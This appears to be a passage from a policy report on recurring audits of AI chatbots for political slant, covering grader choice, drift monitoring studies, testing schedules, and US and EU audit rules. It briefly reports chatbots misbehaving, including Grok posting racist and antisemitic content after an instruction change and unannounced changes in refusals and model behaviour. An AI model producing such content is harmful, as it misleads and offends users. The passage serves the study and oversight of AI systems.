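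Human panels are expensive, as the reader survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed. Raters also get tired, and shortening the task changes what they judge. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people rated summaries instead of full answers, and their scores bunched toward the middle of the scale. The researchers thought this was partly because summaries lose differences in tone.

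A panel's average rating also depends on how many Republicans and Democrats it contains, because Republicans see more left-wing slant than Democrats do in the same answers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, used 34 human raters, only 3 of them Republicans. In a majority vote, the other raters on such a panel could outvote the Republicans every time. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, question the habit of reducing several ratings to one correct label when more than one rating is reasonable. An auditor measuring slant can keep each party's ratings separate and check the model grader against both.

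Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different targets. Experts also miss errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that Forum AI's experts had called true and its model grader had called false, and found that 60 percent of the model's objections were correct or at least debatable.

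### Combining the two and keeping the grader constant

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, combined model and human grading in a way that a small team could manage. The main grader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the study tested no Anthropic models. A second model from another company rescored every pair of answers, and both models rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. Two people then rated 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. The two model graders ranked the tested models consistently.

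An audit of all the leading chatbots can't easily find a strong grader from a company whose chatbot isn't being audited. It can instead use two graders from different companies and report each grader's results separately, as Timoneda did. Nearly all his main findings held with either grader.

A recurring audit must also keep the grader constant. If an auditor had graded the answers from *Clash of Languages* with Gemini in October and GPT-5.4-mini in November, measured even-handedness would have risen from 86 to 97 percent without any change in the chatbots. Small changes to a grader's instructions can also have large effects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a grader of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in its instructions were accepted answers, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of human graders. Examples that were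 mostly rejections had no comparable effect.

The auditor should keep the grader's version, instructions, examples and settings the same from one audit to the next, and treat the grader as new if any of them changes. An open model helps because the auditor can keep a copy that the model's developer can't alter or withdraw.

An auditor who uses a commercial grader needs a fixed set of answers that people from both parties have already rated. The grader scores this set again in every round. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores larger than the usual random variation must come from the grader. When the auditor has to replace the grader, the new one should also regrade the archived answers. In the example above, GPT-5.4-mini would also have passed 97 percent of October's answers, so the audit would have shown no improvement.

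The human ratings can also correct the model's scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical method that estimates how a model's grades differ from people's and adjusts for the difference. For a political audit, the human-rated set would have to cover every topic and chatbot, because a correction learned from answers about taxes may not fit answers about abortion.

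A comparison of human and model graders could show how much human grading an audit needs. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would rate several hundred answers from current chatbots, in random order and with the chatbots' names removed, and several models would score the same answers under the same instructions. If a model's errors affected both sides equally and it ranked the chatbots as each party's raters did, auditors could leave the monthly grading to models and use people only for the fixed set. Auditors could still correct a steady lean in the model's scores. If the lean varied by topic or chatbot, people would have to grade a fresh sample in every round.

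## How quickly an audit result goes out of date

Even with fixed questions and a fixed grader, an audit describes a chatbot only on the days of the test, because the company can change the product at any time. Auditors therefore have to decide when to test again. The main options are to test at each release of a new model, at fixed intervals, or continuously.

### The case for each schedule

The companies themselves test when they release new models. Anthropic runs its paired prompts before every launch, and OpenAI used its evaluation to compare the GPT-5 models with their predecessors. A new model is probably the biggest change a chatbot normally goes through, so a release is when its answers are most likely to change. Testing before launch also lets the developer fix problems before users see them. But this schedule relies on the chatbot staying much the same until the next release.

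Tests at fixed intervals, such as the yearly audits that New York City requires for AI hiring tools, don't depend on the company announcing a change. But they miss any change that begins and ends between two tests, and a company that knows the date of a test can prepare for it.

Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring, with automatic tests every day or every week, because of four properties of language models with the initials DEEP. Models are *dynamic*, because companies adjust them without notice and web search brings in new pages. Their answers are *ephemeral*. The AI summary above Google's search results vanishes when the user closes the page, so anyone who later studies whether such summaries affected an election will need copies saved at the time. Models are *embedded* in larger products, and the small model that runs on a phone may answer differently from the one in a data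 centre. They are also *personalized*, and companies keep storing more about each user.

The first two properties are good reasons to test often, while the other two are mainly reasons to test more versions of the product. A weekly test through one API is no better than a yearly one at detecting differences between phones or between users.

Metaxa and Engler compare monitoring to panel surveys, in which social scientists question the same people repeatedly over years. They concede that monitoring is expensive, and whether it is worth the expense depends on how much chatbots change between releases, which researchers have been measuring since 2023.

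### From ChatGPT's early updates to the 2024 election

The first well-known study was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023. As Facchini summarises in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code very differently in June than in March, and OpenAI had never disclosed when or how it updated them. According to Metaxa and Engler, findings like these are part of the reason many companies now announce changes to their models.

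Two test dates can't show when a change happened or whether it came all at once. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) ran tests almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions about the election and put each to 12 models in 22 forms, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front or "Explain your reasoning" at the end, for a total of 12,606 questions.

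The researchers also sorted the questions by what could change the answers. For 158 questions, such as when the election takes place, a model should give the same answer all season unless someone changes the model. The news could change the answers to the other 415, such as which controversies surround a candidate. Eight of the models had no web access, so the news couldn't affect their answers without an update. Another 32 questions, on subjects such as school mathematics and medicine, had nothing to do with the election and could help detect a change to the whole model.

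To compare thousands of free-text answers, Cen and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings over the whole season and measured how far each day's answer was from that average. The measure was the cosine distance,

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

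where u is the day's embedding and v is the average. It is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. On a chart of daily distances, a slope indicates gradual drift and a step indicates a sudden change.

This method has two drawbacks for an audit of balance. It shows that an answer has changed but not whether it moved left or right. It can also hide a change that comes near the middle of the season. Suppose each answer is described by two numbers, and a model's answers change from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). If the change came three quarters of the way through the season, the distance from the season's average would jump from 0.01 to 0.12. If it came exactly halfway, the average would lie midway between the old answers and the new ones, so the distance would be 0.05 every day. An auditor can avoid this second problem by comparing each day with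 the first few weeks instead of the whole season.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the models' answers. They traced GPT-4o's shift on October 2 to OpenAI, which had just switched the name "GPT-4o" from the May version of the model to the August version. They found no clear reason for shifts on September 3 and September 24. The September 3 shift appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini, and it affected predictions much more than answers about the election process. The wording changed only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, typically said before that date that it wasn't possible to predict vote shares accurately, and afterwards typically began by apologizing for not being able to.

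Two competing companies are unlikely to update several models on the same day, so the cause may have been in the researchers' own software. The researchers also switched to a new version of the model from Perplexity, an AI search company, on September 3, which suggests they were editing their setup at the time. This is only a guess, but the possibility is a good reason for auditors to keep a dated record of all their own changes.

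To save money, Cen and colleagues also cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The version of Claude with web search often spent those tokens restating the question, so its records looked unusually stable. Even so, the project cost about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. The researchers used APIs because most chat apps limited the number of questions, and they would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting the answers.

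### Short episodes in 2025

A company can change a chatbot's politics without releasing a new model. In 2025, xAI did this by changing Grok's instructions, which led to racist and antisemitic posts. Metaxa and Engler note that xAI launched Grok 4 immediately afterward. An auditor who tested only at releases would have tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 at their launches and would have no record of how Grok behaved in between.

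AI Watchman, the monitoring system that Metaxa helped to build, detected less dramatic changes that year. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system uses 3,121 passages, mostly from Wikipedia, about 421 topics. Of these topics, 401 come from the Pew Research Center's research subjects and 20 are ones that China censors heavily. In each round, the system prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the passages and records which ones they refuse. Because the passages are written in a neutral, encyclopedic style, refusals are probably due to the topic itself.

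Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across models. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. But some changes came without an announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of passages about Israel rose substantially. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about abortion pills while Texas legislators were passing a bill against people who send them by mail. A week later, its refusals had returned to their usual level.

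Dai and colleagues treat these coincidences with the news as leads to investigate. That caution is right, because tracking so many topics will turn up some jumps by chance. They grouped the topics into 52 categories, so a year of weekly tests on one model produces 2,704 results. A jump large enough to occur by chance only once in a thousand results would still appear two or three times a year. Refusals of neutral passages also don't show which side a chatbot favours, so an auditor would have to follow up such a jump with questions from both sides.

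### Changes in political lean from version to version

Studies of political lean mostly compare versions of one company's models. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reports more than 3,000 tests of several versions of ChatGPT. Every version came out as left-wing and libertarian, but newer versions were significantly further to the right than older ones. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), Aksoy, Weber and colleagues found the same trend in 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

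Aksoy and colleagues present their method as a reusable framework. The auditor requests each model by a dated name, which is supposed to refer to one fixed version, and asks for its position on political statements in several wordings. Statistical tests then estimate how far each version leans and whether the versions differ by more than chance would explain. The dated names make the comparison repeatable for as long as the company keeps those versions online. But it can't detect anything that happens between releases, and it has the usual problems of political questionnaires.

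In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) also tested models between releases. Every week for 36 weeks, they asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions based on real changes in regulation, covering 12 political topics. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted to the right, slightly overall and more on certain topics. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which is the best evidence so far for testing at releases. The answers also became less certain and more hedged, which by itself can make a model look more centrist.

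Timoneda found that an average can also stay the same while a chatbot's treatment of its users changes. He tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. On abortion, the older model adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while the newer one adapted only to conservatives, yet the average position stayed flat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 is the most liberal answer on a scale. The old model gives liberals an 8, moderates a 5 and conservatives a 2, and the new one gives them a 6, a 6 and a 3. Both average 5, although only the old model adapts equally to both sides.

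Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so no one can test the two models side by side on the same day. Any later study of the change depends on the answers that Timoneda saved.

### Thirty days in the apps

Most of these studies used APIs, which leave out part of what happens in the apps. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested the apps themselves from September 13 to October 12, 2026. It gave the same task twice a day to five configurations: Gemini Flash, Mistral's chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. They scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 16,500 scores.

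The second run measures chance variation, as in Princeton's audit of ChatGPT's memory, and only a difference between days that exceeds this variation can count as drift. On the 40 actions, two answers from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day.

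This extra difference probably isn't drift. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but used the same order for both of a day's runs, so answers from different days also came from differently ordered lists. A day of news can hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010, and the jump appeared in every configuration. Except for Mistral's, answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart. Different models asked on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so waiting 25 days generally changed the scores less than switching models did.

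The scores were stable but differed between administrations. The average was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in this order. Vasilyev had chosen the actions with the help of Claude Opus 5, and the study can't show whether the differences reflect slant or the actions' real effects.

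Three changes in the services interrupted this stability. On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. From then on, the chatbot's comments were three to four times as long, and its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. Its average absolute score for the actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The main visible change in the app that day was a new name for one option.

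Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but from September 18 to 24, on every day except September 22, it answered August 2026. On exactly those six days, its comments were 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less disputed and as having smaller effects. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

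Claude Opus 5 was more neutral on five days between September 15 and 21. At the higher effort setting, the share of actions that it scored as zero rose from 2.5 to 14.3 percent, and the average size of its scores fell from 2.89 to 1.97. Scores moved toward zero for all four administrations, so the gap between the Democratic and Republican ones must have narrowed. This ended on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it. Opus 5's stated cutoff and the length of its comments stayed the same, so the change was visible only in its judgments. An auditor who tested it that week would have found it more neutral than it was for the rest of the month.

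Vasilyev had already seen the data when he picked out these five days, and choosing days that way makes chance patterns look more convincing. As a stricter test, he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, and 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

### A changed service and a replaced model

Facchini studied how long an audit stays valid, using a test of demographic bias rather than viewpoint balance, though a political audit can go out of date in the same ways. Models from five companies read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. In each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and education. Facchini made 248,400 API calls over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

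The study separates two reasons a result can go out of date. In *version drift*, the company keeps the model but serves it differently, for example by adding a safety filter. In *product drift*, the company retires the model, replaces it, or redirects requests for it to another model.

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini requested it by its dated name and sent exactly the same prompts. These are some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

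| Founder | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite instead of ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman instead of man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French instead of white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese instead of US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British instead of US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The model still preferred founders from elite universities, but its preference for French names had disappeared. Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant in the strictest test, which accounts for quirks of individual names and the number of comparisons. Most effects changed far less in the five weeks between the last two tests than in the year before.

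This is a warning for auditors who rely on dated model names, as Aksoy and colleagues recommend. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI altered the model, because Facchini didn't record in 2025 which model the API reported as the source of each answer, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell a new filter from an unannounced model replacement.

The other models' successors also kept the preference for elite founders, but sometimes in another form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,400 more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,400 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The same could happen in a political audit if a chatbot stopped writing weaker essays for one side and started refusing that side's requests instead,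 so an auditor should keep measuring both essay quality and refusals.

Facchini concludes that auditors should test after changes instead of at regular intervals. They would test again whenever a company announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or when the identifier for the setup that produced an answer changes. Facchini argues that the company decides when a result expires, so a fixed interval will always be too long for some models and needlessly short for others.

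Triggering a new audit works well when a model is replaced, because the companies publish the dates. On October 8, 2026, Google disclosed in a changelog that it was redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor who read only the answers could have missed the change. But the notice is often short. The companies' stated minimums range from no notice to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, a company that promised six months gave three.

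Changes in how a company serves a model are harder to use as triggers for a new audit, because companies rarely say when they make them. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's output. Facchini measured Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders at 0.71 standard deviations and, five weeks later, at 0.88, though the API returned the same model name both times. Facchini ran each test only once per date, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs, but no announcement would have prompted anyone to check.

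### Matching the schedule to the change

Broad findings can last for years, but more specific ones go out of date sooner. ChatGPT's models leaned left on questionnaires through several versions, and every model in Facchini's study preferred elite founders on all three dates. The size of an effect can change with the next release, and for Claude Opus 5 it changed within days. An auditor can repeat an old finding about direction with some confidence, but should date any score or ranking.

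The testing schedule determines how soon an auditor notices a change. If a lasting change occurs on a random day, monthly tests detect it after 15 days on average and weekly tests after three or four. Auditors may miss a short change. The chance that a one-day test falls within a six-day episode like Claude Sonnet 5's is 6 in 30 with monthly tests and 6 in 7 with weekly ones.

| Kind of change | Test at each release | Test every month | Test every week |
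|---|---|---|---|
| New model under a new name | Found at once | Found after about 15 days | Found after 3 or 4 days |
| Lasting change under the old name | Found at the next release, mixed with the effects of the new model | Found after about 15 days | Found after 3 or 4 days |
| Change that lasts six days | Usually missed | Found 20% of the time | Found 86% of the time |
| Slow drift | Looks like a jump between versions | Visible after several months | Visible after several months, with more data |

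These figures depend on the auditor repeating each question often enough to distinguish a real change from random variation. With too few repetitions, weekly testing produces more false alarms than monthly testing because it involves more tests.

The evidence supports Metaxa and Engler's claim that chatbots change between releases in ways nobody announces, but it doesn't show that all these changes matter politically. Most of the measured drift was small, some affected only wording, and some may have come from the researchers' setup. The strongest argument for frequent tests is the possibility of an episode like Grok's, which can be serious even if it lasts only a few days.

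Weekly tests cost more than four times as much as monthly tests of the same size. An auditor can reduce the cost by asking a small set of questions every week and the full set once a month, with an extra full test after every release and whenever the small set shows an unusual result. The small set can then prompt a full test even if the company doesn't announce a change. Auditors should ask it through the app, since API tests might never have detected Mistral's switch to a new app. The set could also include a question about the knowledge cutoff, which would add almost no cost and would have revealed Sonnet's change, though not Opus's.

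Daily tests may be worthwhile just before an election. Many more conversations are about voting then, as Anthropic's figures for Claude showed, so even a one-day change in a chatbot's answers could affect far more voters than it would in a quieter week.

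## Who should run the audits, and whether the law should require them

Someone has to run and pay for weekly and monthly tests, year after year. Developers already test their own chatbots, US government buyers have begun to ask for evidence of neutrality, and a few outside research groups monitor chatbots independently. A US senator has proposed requiring yearly outside audits. Critics argue that no government should help decide what counts as a balanced answer.

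### The case for each auditor

Unlike outsiders, developers can test a model before release and fix it, and they can measure slant in real conversations, as OpenAI did with a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They also know when they have changed a model, while outsiders have to infer it from tests. Vasilyev ran tests twice a day for weeks before suspecting that Anthropic was serving a different version of Claude Sonnet 5. But a company that tests itself chooses the questions and the grader, and it can stop publishing the results at any time.

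A large buyer, such as a government agency or a school system, can refuse to buy a chatbot until the seller shows how it tested for slant. This needs no new law, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The buyer's demands may also improve the version that the public uses, since one product is cheaper to build than two, but developers can configure a separate version for the government.

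Only a law can make an unwilling company submit to testing. It can also give auditors the system prompts, logs and change records that outsiders now have to guess at. If every company has to report, one that reports honestly no longer looks worse than competitors that disclose nothing. Investors rely on compulsory financial audits for much the same reasons.

Independent researchers can choose their own standard of balance without anyone's permission. Because people disagree about what balance is, the public may learn more from several audits with rival definitions than from one official score. Researchers can also start an audit within days when a chatbot misbehaves, and most of the public evidence about unannounced changes comes from them. However, their grants end, and companies can close their accounts.

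### The federal order and the memo

The US government has chosen to act through its own purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy but not the chatbots that the public uses. That December, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out two principles.

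The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses" to favour an ideological dogma. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

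The word "intentionally" matters here. If a model leans left only because of its training text, the developer hasn't intentionally encoded anything, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the model "manipulates" its responses. Much of the lean that auditors have measured may be unintended. The exception for visible judgments also seems to let a developer give its model partisan instructions as long as users can read them.

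Every vendor has to supply an acceptable-use policy, user guides, the developer's summary of how it built and tested the product (a model, system or data card), and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for these reports.

Bias test results are on a second list of items, which an agency may request if its planned use of the model calls for more assurance. The list also includes system prompts, filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and scores on ambiguous questions as opposed to straightforward ones. Vought's example of a bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method that Anthropic uses. He tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

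Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write these requirements into their purchasing rules and to give their staff a process for reporting violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But the memo contains no passing score, testing schedule or role for an outside auditor, so a vendor could meet the memo's minimum requirements without anyone having measured its model's slant. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

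### What agencies have done since March 2026

Some agencies have gone further than the memo. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) told contracting officers to include a clause on the two principles in every contract in which AI plays a predominant part. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The product must undergo tests for accuracy and bias before anyone uses it, followed by periodic reports. Vendors must also support independent testing, such as "prompt-pair bias analysis, ambiguity resolution, and drift monitoring".

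An auditor would recognise most of that list, but the department doesn't say how often to test or how much slant is too much. For now, it also exempts the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run its national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, changed two parts of its draft AI contract clause between March and June. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that models may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft dropped that reference, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes. It also required contractors to ensure that a model followed the principles, rather than only make commercial efforts to ensure it, according to Jenner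 & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

Contractors objected that they couldn't promise this. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition whose members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because many of them resell or build on other companies' models. Palantir, a data-analysis company that also relies on other companies' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule.

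The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors now need to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model is accurate and objective. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's output.

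The seven-day rule is the most useful part for recurring audits, since outsiders usually learn of such changes late or never. But a contractor can report an increase in bias only if it measured bias before and after the change, and the clause doesn't specify how to measure it.

Other agencies have done less. The Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) lists the memo as a reference and includes a general duty to monitor accuracy and objectivity. It also has the department delete prompts and answers after seven days unless they count as official records. An employee who complains about a slanted answer more than a week after receiving it may therefore have no copy to show. This is also a bad rule for audits of drift, because they depend on old answers.

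### Yearly audits by law

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants to require audits beyond government purchases. In March 2026 she released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which runs to almost 300 pages. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) justifies the draft's audit requirement by citing a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". The reader ratings and short policy questions of 2025 and 2026 partly support her, since most chatbots leaned left on them, but these tests were mostly about policies, not politicians.

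Section 801 of Blackburn's bill, whose full title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would require each provider of a "high-risk" AI system to have an independent third party audit it every year "to detect any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to its networks and systems, and could not misrepresent anything. It would have to send a report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, within 180 days of the audit's completion. The FTC could treat a breach of these duties as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

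The access provisions are far better than anything auditors have now. However, the draft doesn't define viewpoint discrimination, which could mean at least two things, and a chatbot could do one without the other. It might write a weaker essay for one side's position, which paired prompts would detect. Or it might give Republican and Democratic users different service, which an auditor would have to test for with simulated users or volunteers' accounts.

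It is also doubtful that the draft would require an audit of ChatGPT. A system is high-risk if it "poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights, or economic security" because of the context in which it is deployed. The examples are education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the FTC would decide which systems qualify. A program that ranks job applicants almost certainly would. A general chatbot that answers questions about tariffs fits none of the examples well, though the FTC could argue that it affects voting rights or that students use it in school. The draft defines "artificial intelligence chatbot" separately and uses the term for other duties, but section 801 doesn't mention chatbots. As written, the section could require yearly political audits of hiring tools that never discuss politics, while exempting chatbots that millions of people ask about elections.

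The draft's audit duty would apply to every provider of a high-risk system, including small companies. By contrast, the draft limits its yearly ethics training to organisations above certain thresholds, such as $500 million in revenue or the data of a million people.

The timetable is the other problem. If a chatbot began to favour one side the day after an audit, the next audit would come about a year later, and the FTC might not see the report for another six months. Many models are on the market for less than eighteen months, and a short episode like Grok's in 2025 could fall between two audits. The section does not require anyone to publish the report, so it would go only to the FTC.

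The draft has little chance of becoming law in this form. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it non-binding. In *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*, the CHRO Association, a group of human-resources executives, judged that related legislation was unlikely to pass before the midterms and would have almost no chance if Democrats won either chamber. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that talks between the White House and Congress in June did include two other parts of the package, on children's online safety and digital replicas of people. A later bill could still copy the audit section.

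### The case against an official standard

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes the audits even though it agrees that some developers have trained models to promote an ideology. It would rely on competition instead. It argues that a market with many chatbots of different leanings lets people pick one that suits them, whereas compulsory audits would push every company toward the same bland product. Cato also predicts an "AI-audit industrial complex", in which firms that sell audits benefit from more of them.

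Cato adds that the law could hurt the conservatives it is meant to protect. If a company built a chatbot for a religious community and promised to keep certain content out, an auditor could call that viewpoint discrimination. Cato also warns that, because "viewpoint" is a broad category, a chatbot for Jewish users might have to provide antisemitic content.

Competition works well when buyers know what they are choosing, but no reader can detect slant from one answer, and reader ratings of Grok show that a chatbot's reputation can differ from its measured lean. Buyers need test results to choose the leaning they want, so public audits would make the market Cato favors work better. A law could also exempt products with an openly declared viewpoint, much as the federal order exempts judgments that users can see.

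Cato's worry about political pressure is harder to answer. Section 801 orders companies to look for discrimination, not to retrain anything, but the reports would go to an agency whose leaders the president appoints. A company that needs that agency's goodwill may change its chatbot without a formal order. Cato points to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of Claude. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one.

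An official standard can change quickly. The GSA produced three drafts of its standard between March and September 2026, all under one administration, and the next administration could decide to look for a different ideology. An audit that followed the official definition would have to change its test each time, so its new scores could not be compared with earlier ones.

American free speech law may settle part of this dispute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. A law that punished slanted chatbots would probably violate that rule if the chatbots' answers count as the developer's speech, but it is not certain that they do. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against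 the companion service Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

A law that only requires reports is easier to defend in court, but it could still be struck down. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. A compulsory report on viewpoint discrimination looks similar, although an outside auditor would write the findings. The government has more freedom when it is the customer, since nobody has a right to sell it a chatbot. Even then, the Supreme Court has held that it can't use a funding condition to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme.

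Another objection, raised by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, is that a duty of neutrality is hard to enforce because models give varying answers to the same prompt. One slanted answer does prove very little. But regulators routinely deal with variable products, and a rule about the rate of failures over many repetitions would be workable if people agreed on what counts as a failure.

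Cost seems the weakest objection for the largest companies. Cen and colleagues monitored 12 models through an election season for less than $50,000, including free credits. An official audit with lawyers and human graders would cost far more, but still little for a company the size of OpenAI. Cost matters more for a small firm with one hiring tool, yet the draft would treat both alike.

### Compulsory audits in New York and Europe

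New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group and divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. It only requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

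Few employers appear to have published these audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. How many of the other employers broke the law cannot be known, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to count. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

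*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience of the system. It concluded that vague definitions had left companies and auditors to interpret the law themselves, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

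A chatbot law would avoid some of these failures, because a regulator can easily keep a list of the ten or so largest chatbots, and if the law named them, their makers could not claim that the definition excluded them. But the audits would be harder to carry out, because viewpoint balance has no agreed measure, whereas New York's auditors had an agreed number to calculate.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but they don't measure whether it favours a side. ChatGPT's search feature comes under the same rules once the European Commission designates it. By OpenAI's own count, the feature had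 about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold.

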